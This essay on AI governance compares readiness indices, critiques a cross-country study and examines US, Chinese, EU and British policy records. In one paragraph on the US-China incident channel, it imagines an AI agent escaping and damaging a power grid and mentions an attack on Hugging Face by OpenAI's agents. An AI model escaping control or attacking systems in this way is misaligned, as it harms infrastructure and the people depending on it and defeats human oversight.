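A country's rank can also depend on who publishes the index. In July 2026, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai released an AI governance index that placed the United States first and China second, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). In the 2023 readiness index, China came about fifteenth, with a score of about 70, because it lost marks on open government and ethics. A study of whether well-governed countries have more influence could reach opposite conclusions about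 China depending on which index it used.

The United States is the clearest example of how a country can score high on readiness with little record of governing AI. It scored 84.8 in the 2023 readiness index, the highest of any country, because of its technology companies, infrastructure and public institutions, even though it has little national AI law.

### A study of readiness in 193 countries

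The most relevant statistical study is *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, published in July 2026 by Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues. It starts with the 2023 readiness scores of 193 countries and adds the IMF index, the UN's e-government index, broadband subscriptions per 100 people, and a Stanford University composite of AI investment, publications, talent and policies. About 149 countries had enough data for the core sample.

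The five measures agreed closely. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently several scores rise and fall together, was 0.93 out of a possible 1. (It is different from Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between coders.) Alpha depends on the number of measures, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

An alpha of 0.93 across five measures implies an average correlation of about 0.73 between them. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues conclude that all five track one underlying factor, which they call AI capacity. But two of the measures, broadband subscriptions and the e-government index, are not specific to AI, so the common factor might equally be general digital development or wealth.

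Countries with high readiness scores also had much better digital government. An extra 10 points of readiness was associated with an extra 0.06 to 0.08 on the UN's e-government index, which runs from 0 to 1. Readiness also correlated with political stability, at about 0.65. Data on diplomatic reach were limited, but countries with high readiness tended to have more missions abroad.

None of these outcomes measures influence. The main one, e-government, covers services that a state offers its own residents. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that digitally capable states are better placed to take part in international talks. That may be true, but a country can offer good online services without influencing other countries in those talks.

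The study's predictor and outcome also overlap. *Data Critique*, a page from a University of California, Los Angeles project, lists the sources of the older, three-heading version of the readiness index, including the UN's e-government survey and the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators. The study therefore used readiness scores that probably contained e-government data to predict e-government scores. The researchers acknowledge that this overlap makes a strong correlation likely, and describe political stability as a more independent outcome. But their stability measure comes from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, so it is fully independent only if Oxford Insights used other indicators from that collection in its index.

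One of the study's main results is also arithmetically inconsistent. It gives 0.82 for both the coefficient and R², the share of the variation that the model accounts for. When one variable is used to predict another and both are measured in standard deviations, R² is the square of the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.82 therefore implies an R² of 0.67, while an R² of 0.82 implies a coefficient of 0.91. At least one figure must be wrong or come from a different model, perhaps one that also included world regions.

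Other figures in the study make 0.91 more likely than 0.82. The model's predictor combined the readiness index and the IMF index, which correlate with each other at about 0.86. The readiness index correlates with e-government at about 0.89. If the two indices are weighted equally, a combined correlation of 0.82 would require the IMF index to correlate with e-government at only about 0.69, which would be surprisingly low for measures that agree so closely. The link is strong whichever figure is right, so the inconsistency casts doubt on the precision of the result but not its direction.

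### What happened when readiness rose

Comparing countries at one moment cannot show whether readiness improves results, so Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also compared each country with itself over time, using about 495 yearly observations of about 177 countries between 2019 and 2023. This removes the influence of every lasting difference between countries, such as size, history and long-standing wealth. They tested whether a country whose readiness had risen more than usual then saw better results, and found effects close to zero.

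The study also examined the three years before and after each country adopted its first national AI strategy, using countries without a strategy for comparison. The effects were again small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Neither test was likely to find much. The UN publishes e-government scores only every two years, and the researchers filled each gap by repeating the previous score. A country's 2023 score was therefore its 2022 score, so using 2022 readiness to predict it left no time for readiness to have an effect. The repeated scores also hid any change between surveys. Three years is a short time for a strategy to change a civil service, and some strategies have no effect at all. Any effect the tests did find, even a large one, would have been on public services rather than diplomacy.

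As a further check, the researchers reversed the order, using readiness in 2023 to "predict" e-government in 2022. They found no significant link, and took this as consistent with readiness driving digital government instead of the reverse. But the test in the original order had also found almost no link, so the comparison does not favour either direction.

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues describe readiness as a sign of "latent capacity", meaning skills and institutions that a country might later turn into influence. They say they have not shown that readiness drives diplomatic influence now. The evidence supports this cautious conclusion. They also warn that a high score does not prove good governance, and cite China, which combines high readiness with pervasive state surveillance.

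Some descriptive evidence links readiness to influence. High-readiness countries dominated the early membership of the OECD's AI principles and the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded by fifteen members that supports joint research and policy work. But most OECD members are rich, and rich countries tend to have high readiness scores, so high-readiness countries were bound to dominate the early membership of the OECD's principles.

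The General Assembly allows a fairer comparison because every member can propose a text. Austria, China, Mexico, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States have each led prominent resolutions there on AI or autonomous weapons. The Netherlands, South Korea and the United States were among the ten countries with the highest readiness scores in 2023. Those ten countries make up about 5% of the UN's members but account for half of these six governments, which fits the idea that capacity helps. Governments outside the top ten can also lead resolutions, as Austria, China and Mexico did. Because these six cases were chosen for their prominence, they cannot show whether readiness, wealth or something else made the difference.

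### Influence from supply chains and position

Other researchers trace countries' influence to what they control and whom they are connected to. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), from the same Fudan centre, describes four inequalities among countries: in infrastructure, in capital and models, in the reach of their regulations, and in influence within international bodies. In 2025, the United States received $285.9 billion of the world's $344.7 billion in private AI investment, or 83%, while China received $12.4 billion. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total.

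According to Cai and Guan, developing countries have the most influence in forums whose decisions are the least binding. They have numbers and legitimacy in the General Assembly, but much of the practical work takes place in technical standards bodies and through export controls and bilateral technology agreements, where few of them have the experts or leverage to take part. Counting the General Assembly votes they win would therefore overstate their influence on the rules that companies follow.

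Cai and Guan also find large differences among developing countries. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have enough market power, capital or diplomatic standing to promote their own rules. Pacific and Caribbean states mostly adopt templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional organisations. Most members of the African Union treat AI mainly as a tool for development. Cai and Guan argue that for many of these governments, crop warnings, public health, schooling and digital identity matter more than catastrophic risks from frontier models. If so, a warning of catastrophe might not persuade them even if the speaker has a good record, because they doubt that the risk is urgent rather than that the speaker is sincere.

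Cai and Guan consider regulatory capacity as well as infrastructure, research, capital and skills when they assess influence. They say that publishing a national strategy is not the same as being able to govern, which is another reason not to expect much from the study of first strategies. But they group countries by judgement, using several kinds of data, and do not test which capability matters most. India, for example, has a large market, many engineers and a seat in many forums, and its influence could come from any of these.

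Tran calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states" and attributes their influence largely to their positions in networks. Network theory distinguishes several kinds of position. A country can have many direct ties, as Singapore does with its region, or ties to the most powerful members, as South Korea does with the United States and China through its chip industry. It can also be a bridge between groups that have few other links, which is how Tran sees India, because it works with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad partnership while also speaking for developing countries.

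India used its 2023 G20 presidency to promote the slogan "AI for All". Tran says that major governments then began to mention development more when they discussed AI. Tran expected India's 2026 summit to continue the trend. The New Delhi declaration fits that forecast, but India was the host both times and could choose the theme, so a host with a worse record of governing AI might have achieved the same.

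Domestic governance still matters in Tran's account, since Singapore's influence depends partly on foreign trust in how it audits and certifies AI. A good domestic record may therefore help most when a country already has connections through which others can use its rules. Tran uses case studies and does not calculate any of the network measures, so the idea remains untested.

### How wealth could create a false link

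Wealth can make a good record look influential even if the record has no effect, because a rich country can afford both AI inspectors and a large team of diplomats. High-income countries dominate the top of the IMF index, according to the World Bank. The next table uses invented numbers for 100 countries, half rich and half poor, that compete to chair UN working groups. A country "enforces" if it has penalised someone under its AI rules.

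| Countries | Number | Won a chair | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, enforces | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Rich, does not enforce | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Poor, enforces | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Poor, does not enforce | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| All that enforce | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All that do not enforce | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Rich countries win a chair 60% of the time and poor ones 10% of the time, whether or not they enforce their rules at home. But most countries that enforce their rules are rich, so overall they win chairs two and a half times as often as the others. A researcher who ignored income would report that enforcement raises the chance of a chair by 30 percentage points, although it has no effect here.

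Comparing rich countries with other rich countries, and poor with poor, removes the error only because some rich countries do not enforce their rules and some poor ones do. The comparison here depends heavily on these exceptions, of which there are ten in each group. If every rich country enforced its rules and no poor country did, no statistical method could separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of wealth.

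Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues controlled for income per person, population and region, and still found a link between readiness and e-government. Wealth alone therefore doesn't explain their result, but the shared inputs might. Even with income held constant, e-government doesn't measure influence.

### A better statistical test

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues suggest that the next study examine which countries join, lead and sponsor work in bodies that govern AI. To shed light on records at home, the study would need to measure what governments have enforced rather than their readiness.

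| Part of the test | What researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Suspected cause | Final penalties, orders to stop using a system, and compensation paid to people harmed by AI |
| First outcome | Share of a government's written proposals that survive in the adopted text |
| Second outcome | Number of co-sponsors from outside the government's own bloc |
| Third outcome | Chairs and panel seats won, compared with other candidates from the same region |
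| Held constant | Income per person, market size and computing power |

The basic model would be:

influence = a + b × enforcement two years earlier + c × income per person + d × market size + e × computing power + year effects + error

Researchers would estimate b separately for each outcome. For co-sponsors, b is the number of extra supporters associated with one more serious penalty, among countries with equal wealth, market size and computing power. Measuring enforcement two years before the outcome makes it less likely that a government won a chair first and then tightened its rules to look suitable for it. Wealth, market size and computing power should be measured before the enforcement, because strict rules might drive data centres elsewhere.

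The three controls are income, which accounts for large diplomatic missions; market size, which accounts for the pressure on foreign companies that Bradford describes; and computing power, which accounts for the leverage of countries that others depend on for chips or models. Researchers should measure computing power in processing capacity, because counts of data centres give a small building the same weight as a vast one and vary with the source. Cai and Guan, for example, cite two counts for the United States, one above 5,400 and the other above 4,438.

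A government can also attract more sponsors by asking for less, just as the mild text on military AI won far more votes in 2025 than Mexico's stronger one on nuclear command. Coders who do not know the sponsors should therefore rate how much each text demands, so that researchers can compare texts of similar strength. Seats on the UN's scientific panel are weaker evidence of a government's influence than chair positions, because panel members may owe their places to their own reputations.

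Even a careful study would detect only fairly large effects. With 150 countries, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.23 between enforcement and influence after controls, which means enforcement would explain about 5% of the remaining variation in influence. The chance would probably be lower in practice, because most governments have imposed few penalties or none. Many of the governments that have imposed penalties may be EU members, which apply the same law and negotiate together, so researchers should not treat them as 27 separate cases.

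A second version of the test would examine pairs of countries. For each draft resolution, researchers would record whether each of the other governments co-sponsored it and how much that government traded with the proposer. If enforcement attracted co-sponsors mainly from countries that sell a great deal to the proposer, market power would be the likelier explanation. If it also attracted countries that sell little to the proposer, their governments had probably learned something from the enforcement record itself. Twenty drafts and 190 potential co-sponsors would give 3,800 decisions, but the result would be much less certain than that number suggests because the decisions would concern only twenty drafts.

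Penalties against frontier AI developers should be modelled separately from penalties for wrongful benefit decisions or biased hiring tools. Researchers could then see whether a good record on present harms wins support for texts about catastrophic risk, or only for texts about present harms. Few governments have yet penalised a frontier developer, so researchers may have to wait several years to make that comparison.

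## Case studies of the United States, China and the European Union

A case study follows a few governments closely to find out why each one got its way. Statistics on many countries can't explain this, though they can show that good domestic records and influence are correlated. Researchers put events in order to rule out any cause that came after its supposed effect, then compare the reasons officials gave with how other governments reacted. This method can show that an explanation fails in a particular case, but not how often it holds.

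The United States, China and the European Union are hard cases for testing whether a government's record at home gives it influence abroad, because each has influence whatever its record. American companies design the most advanced chips and many of the leading models, Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can download, and the EU has about 450 million consumers, so other governments have to plan around them. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to agree an AI safety pact at the G20 in 2027, but he would need American and Chinese approval, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. The cases are most useful when a record changes, because if a government's record gets much worse and its influence stays the same, the record was probably not the source of that influence.

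### The United States before and after 2025

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required any company that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the government about the training, its security and the results of safety tests. No publicly known model had used that many then. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, so companies could not decline. He also told agencies to deal with discrimination in housing, benefits and criminal justice. In March 2024 his budget office gave agencies until December to put safeguards on any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or to stop using it.

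Kamala Harris could therefore point to binding duties at home when she spoke in London that week, and she announced an American AI safety institute on the same trip. This sequence fits the theory of costly signalling, since the government burdened its own companies before asking anything of others. But diplomats usually settle a summit text in the weeks beforehand, so the executive order probably changed few minds at Bletchley.

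Two General Assembly resolutions provide better evidence. The Assembly adopted both without a vote in 2024. The American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, adopted in March, had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. A Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, adopted in July, had more than 140. The two governments won similar support within four months despite very different records. Both resolutions required little of anyone, which may explain that support better than either government's record does.

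President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a regulation that would have made the companies' reports routine. But he kept more of the rules on present harms. A memorandum from his budget office that April still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI in advance, assess its effects and offer people a human review, but dropped the separate duty to look for algorithmic discrimination. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

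Enforcement has also weakened but has not disappeared. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years after its system had wrongly marked customers as shoplifters. Two years later, the commission set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, saying the order burdened innovation.

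Some US states regulate AI through their own laws. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

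These state laws impose real costs on companies, but they are poor evidence of what the national government intends. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July against a proposed moratorium on such laws, so Congress was not simply following him. A foreign official who counted California's law as part of the American record would be crediting the federal government with a rule the president was trying to weaken.

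At the federal level, voluntary promises have replaced the binding duty to report. On 29 September 2026, six days after the United States told the Security Council that it opposed a global regulator, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Biden had done the reverse, collecting voluntary promises from companies in July 2023 and imposing the duty to report three months later.

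Defenders of this record say that existing law already covers fraud, discrimination and dangerous products, and that rules written too early would protect large companies and help China. Critics reply that regulators relying on existing law usually act after the damage is done, which is too late for a catastrophe, and that companies can leave a voluntary accord when it becomes expensive. The critics have the stronger case on frontier models, because ordinary consumer law does not require developers to disclose test results before release. On AI already in use, the two sides disagree mostly about how vigorously agencies apply the powers they have.

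If binding rules had been a main source of American influence, that influence should have fallen after January 2025. In some respects it did, as when the UN General Assembly passed its 2025 resolution on military AI over American opposition. More often, partners kept working with the United States and changed their language. In December 2025, the international network of safety institutes, which the United States had convened in San Francisco in 2024, dropped the word "safety" from its name. By early 2026, governments had also produced a summit declaration in New Delhi that the United States could sign.

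Access to chips is the best rival explanation. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a rule the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. A government that hopes for a licence has good reason to stay on good terms with the United States, however the United States governs AI at home. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said four days later that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Yet his administration has a programme to export American AI, so buyers cannot be sure how much access they will get.

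### China's rules and what they leave out

China began to regulate consumer AI earlier than most countries, and its rules are binding.

| Subject | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register influential algorithms; let users turn off personal recommendations |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | January 2023 | Label them; verify users' identities |
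| Generative AI for the public | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data |
| Human-like AI services | July 2026 | Protect users, especially children, from dependence and other harm |

Chinese authorities enforce these rules, including against large companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported in June 2025 that the first stage of one campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. Just before the rules on human-like services took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like AI agents. China has a stronger record than the United States if the only test is whether a government will inconvenience its own technology companies.

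The same rules also serve censorship, however. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are expected to test a chatbot with at least 500 questions it should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The chatbot passes if it refuses at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The content it must avoid includes discrimination and false information, but the first category listed is anything that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system.

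The rules also apply mostly to companies, while the police are among the heaviest users of AI. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police used in Xinjiang, a region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app was connected to a system that flagged people as suspicious for reasons as slight as using too much electricity. China has since restricted how companies may use facial recognition, but victims of the police system have had no comparable remedy.

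Chinese diplomats and others who defend China's record point to rules that China passed while other governments were still debating. Critics say that a state which uses AI for mass surveillance has no claim to lead on AI governance. Both sides have their facts right but disagree about what counts as governing AI well. China's binding rules mostly cover content, services and personal data. It addresses loss of control over AI in most detail in a voluntary framework, which a standards committee revised in September 2025.

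### Who joined China's initiatives

Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and two months after China's rules on generative AI took effect. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. He told delegates, many from developing countries, that AI risked becoming a "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China offered training, research partnerships and open-source models.

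For a year no country formally announced that it would join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. Guterres attended the ceremony, and eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but the organisation had not yet settled its leadership or internal rules, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July,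 according to Fudan University (2026).

China's rules on human-like AI took effect the day before the founding ceremony, but the timing was almost certainly a coincidence. The rules had been in preparation for months, and governments do not decide to join an international organisation overnight. China's offers better explain why countries joined. Free models and trained engineers are of practical use to a country that cannot afford the leading American models. Many of the founders also already had close political or economic ties with Beijing. If China's record at home had attracted the new members, they would probably praise or copy its labelling rules.

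The turnout in Shanghai also suggests that governments had some caution about joining. The conference that followed the ceremony drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Well under half that number of governments had joined by the end of the month. Attending required little commitment, but joining meant identifying with a Chinese-led body before anyone knew how it would work.

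Few governments act as if they must choose between the Chinese and American approaches to AI. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes such a choice, between an open, inclusive Chinese approach and an American one based on export controls. But Brazil and Indonesia, which helped to found the Shanghai organisation, both need American licences for advanced chips. They have reasons to stay on good terms with both powers, and their signatures do not mean that they prefer Chinese rules to American ones.

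### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Official contacts between the United States and China on AI go back to Biden's meeting with Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Officials from the two countries met once to discuss AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi revived the idea of official talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that the planned talks would be the first on AI under Trump.

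The talks took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington on 24 September, the two leaders agreed to make the dialogue permanent and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

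Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads relations with China, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments' accounts of what they agreed do not fully match.

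| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange after September | "By" November | "In" November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved | AI always under human control; no mention of limits on weapons |
| Wider safeguards | "Joint guardrails" | Closer coordination on safety risks |

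The September wording comes from the two governments' statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together. The statements differ only slightly. The White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

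The November differences matter more. Bessent told CNBC that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the version published by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but that could describe almost any safety policy.

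Bessent's version also leaves unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation and let the software choose each target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the American government has not said which it means. Neither side has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions were for people. He also thinks researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war.

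Trump's "joint guardrails" were even less specific. He announced them on 20 November without saying what they would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to WGCU. In Shenzhen that week he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported. The two positions are consistent if he objects to rules made by many countries but not to a bargain between two. That would also explain why the United States could accept a principle about military AI from Xi after voting against a much milder process at the UN. Other countries gain little from such a bargain, because they cannot hold either side to it.

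By early December, the dialogue had produced an agreed channel, a spoken understanding about military decisions and a promise of guardrails. Press accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention any exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 in Miami later that month.

Neither country's record at home had much to do with this result. The United States had few binding rules on frontier models and China had many rules on content, but each talked to the other because it was the only rival with comparable AI. The theory of cheap talk explains fairly well why the agreement was narrow. Both governments want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, so each has reason to believe some of what the other says about incidents. They do not share an interest in revealing how far their armed forces rely on AI.

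A government's record at home could matter once someone uses the channel. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company escaped and damaged an American power grid, and Beijing reported it as an accident. Washington would have to decide quickly whether to believe this, which would be easier if China had a history of investigating such escapes and punishing the companies responsible. Likewise, how the United States responds to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could affect whether Beijing would believe a similar message from Washington.

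Explanations for the talks differ. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted them because it feared China's progress and new partnerships. Other observers thought China was the more anxious side. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who said China needed to stop the spiral of American export controls. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan said the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

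Cui's reading fits the events of November best. The new chip rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi, and Bessent's department helped write it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The same officials were negotiating with China about shared dangers and trying to slow it down. China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate, but Xi went ahead with the meeting, so the rule evidently did not end the talks. It may still limit them, because a government will hesitate to show a rival how it tests its best models if it thinks that rival wants to hold it back.

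### The European Union's law and its delay

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most extensive attempt in any large market to cover both present harms and frontier models in one law. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who receives benefits. It also covers general-purpose models. Developers of those that could pose systemic risks have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks. These duties apply by default to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold for reporting under Biden's 2023 order.

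Some EU members opposed binding rules on AI models. France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic AI risk in early November 2023. Later that month, they circulated a paper arguing that model developers should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France in particular was concerned about Mistral, a French developer that might have to comply. The European Parliament wanted binding duties and largely got them, so the final law alone does not show that France tried to weaken it.

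Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December it had held these powers for four months, less time than its large technology cases usually take. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed a code of practice that helps them show they comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

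European regulators can also use older laws against AI that harms people now. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €30.5 million for building a database from photographs taken from the internet. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. Bradford's theory of market power would predict this response, because a company with nothing to sell in Europe has little reason to obey.

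The EU then postponed the duties that would most help people harmed by AI. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

| Part of the law | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
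| Enforcement against their developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU kept its timetable for the most capable models and delayed protection for job applicants and benefit claimants. The reasons officials gave do not support the view that catastrophic risk displaced attention to present harms, though the dates alone might suggest it. The Commission said that companies could not comply because the technical standards were late, and dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, citing cost. Neither argument relied on warnings of catastrophe. The same amendment also addressed present harms by banning AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December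 2026.

Defenders of the delay say that rules cannot protect people until companies know how to follow them, and that the new dates give companies and regulators time to prepare properly. More than 120 civil society groups opposed the wider package of changes, which also affected data protection, arguing that it weakened rights to suit industry. In February 2025, the Commission had already dropped a proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Late standards were a real problem, but they cannot explain that decision, so the critics have good grounds to see a broader retreat on compensating victims.

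### Whether other countries followed

Canada, Japan and Colorado turned away from the European approach before the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Canada's bill on high-impact AI lapsed that January, Japan passed a law without penalties in May, and Colorado postponed its own law in August. The delay cannot have caused these decisions, although the same worries about cost and American competition may have influenced all of them.

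Other governments went ahead with AI laws after the Commission's proposal. Vietnam passed a law that sorts AI by risk three weeks later, in December 2025. South Korea's law, which sets duties for "high-impact" AI, took effect in January 2026, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Neither country followed the EU's law closely, and they seem to have adopted its categories more readily than its penalties. The maximum fine in South Korea is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), while in the EU a company with $100 billion in yearly turnover could be fined $3 billion for breaking a high-risk duty.

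Some countries that borrowed from EU AI rules have also joined China's new organisation. Vietnam signed the organisation's agreement seven months after passing its AI law. Kazakhstan, a founding member, adopted an AI law with risk categories in November 2025. Brazil also became a founding member, after its Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024. A government can take a legal template from Europe and still go to China for training and models.

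There is little evidence that the delay hurt the EU's standing. In Pew Research Center's spring 2025 survey, a median of 53% of people across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU's lead suggests that its reputation for regulation earned it some public trust, but the survey came before the delay. Repeating the questions after July 2026 would be a better test, particularly outside Europe, where fewer people have a personal stake in the answer.

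The alternative explanations for the EU's influence are its market and the convenience of copying its law. American developers signed the code of practice because they want to sell in Europe, despite their own government's dislike of European regulation. Officials drafting their country's first AI law also save much work by starting from one that already defines a high-risk system. Leadership by example cannot mean that other governments copied the EU's high-risk duties after seeing them work, because those duties will not apply in Europe until December 2027 at the earliest.

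## Case studies of Britain and smaller states

Britain, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands and Australia have much less market power than the United States, China or the EU, so if a good record of governing AI brings influence abroad, it should matter most for countries like these. They are an imperfect test of this idea because the Netherlands shares the EU's market, South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory chips in AI data centres, and all five are rich and have close ties to the United States.

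### Britain before the summit

In September 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring robots to care for the old or "pink-eyed terminators" to cull the human race. He also called Britain a global leader in responsible technology. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), notes that the speech did not immediately lead to any policy.

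At home, the government decided in 2018 to leave AI to existing regulators, such as the data-protection office. One of these, the equality regulator, published no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021. A white paper of March 2023 kept this approach. It set out five principles, including fairness and a way to contest decisions, but gave regulators no new powers to enforce them. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, saw advantages in this approach, because a hospital's diagnostic software needs closer scrutiny than a warehouse's delivery planner. But they warned that the government's enthusiasm for weaker checks, and Britain's dependence on decisions made elsewhere, could make the country a "reluctant follower".

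Britain had also had a very public failure with an algorithm. In August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped school exams, England's exam regulator used one to set grades, and it lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, and ministers abandoned the algorithm's results within a week.

### The dispute over Bletchley's agenda

In 2018, a House of Lords committee first suggested that Britain host a summit on the ethical use of AI. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed existential risk with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one in June, and his government focused it on frontier models rather than the ethical use of AI.

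Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, defended the narrow agenda, saying that nobody had yet done in-depth work solely on frontier AI. Marsh, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, replied in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that well-funded organisations with links to technology companies were already doing such work. Marsh wanted governments to focus on people with less power, such as welfare claimants.

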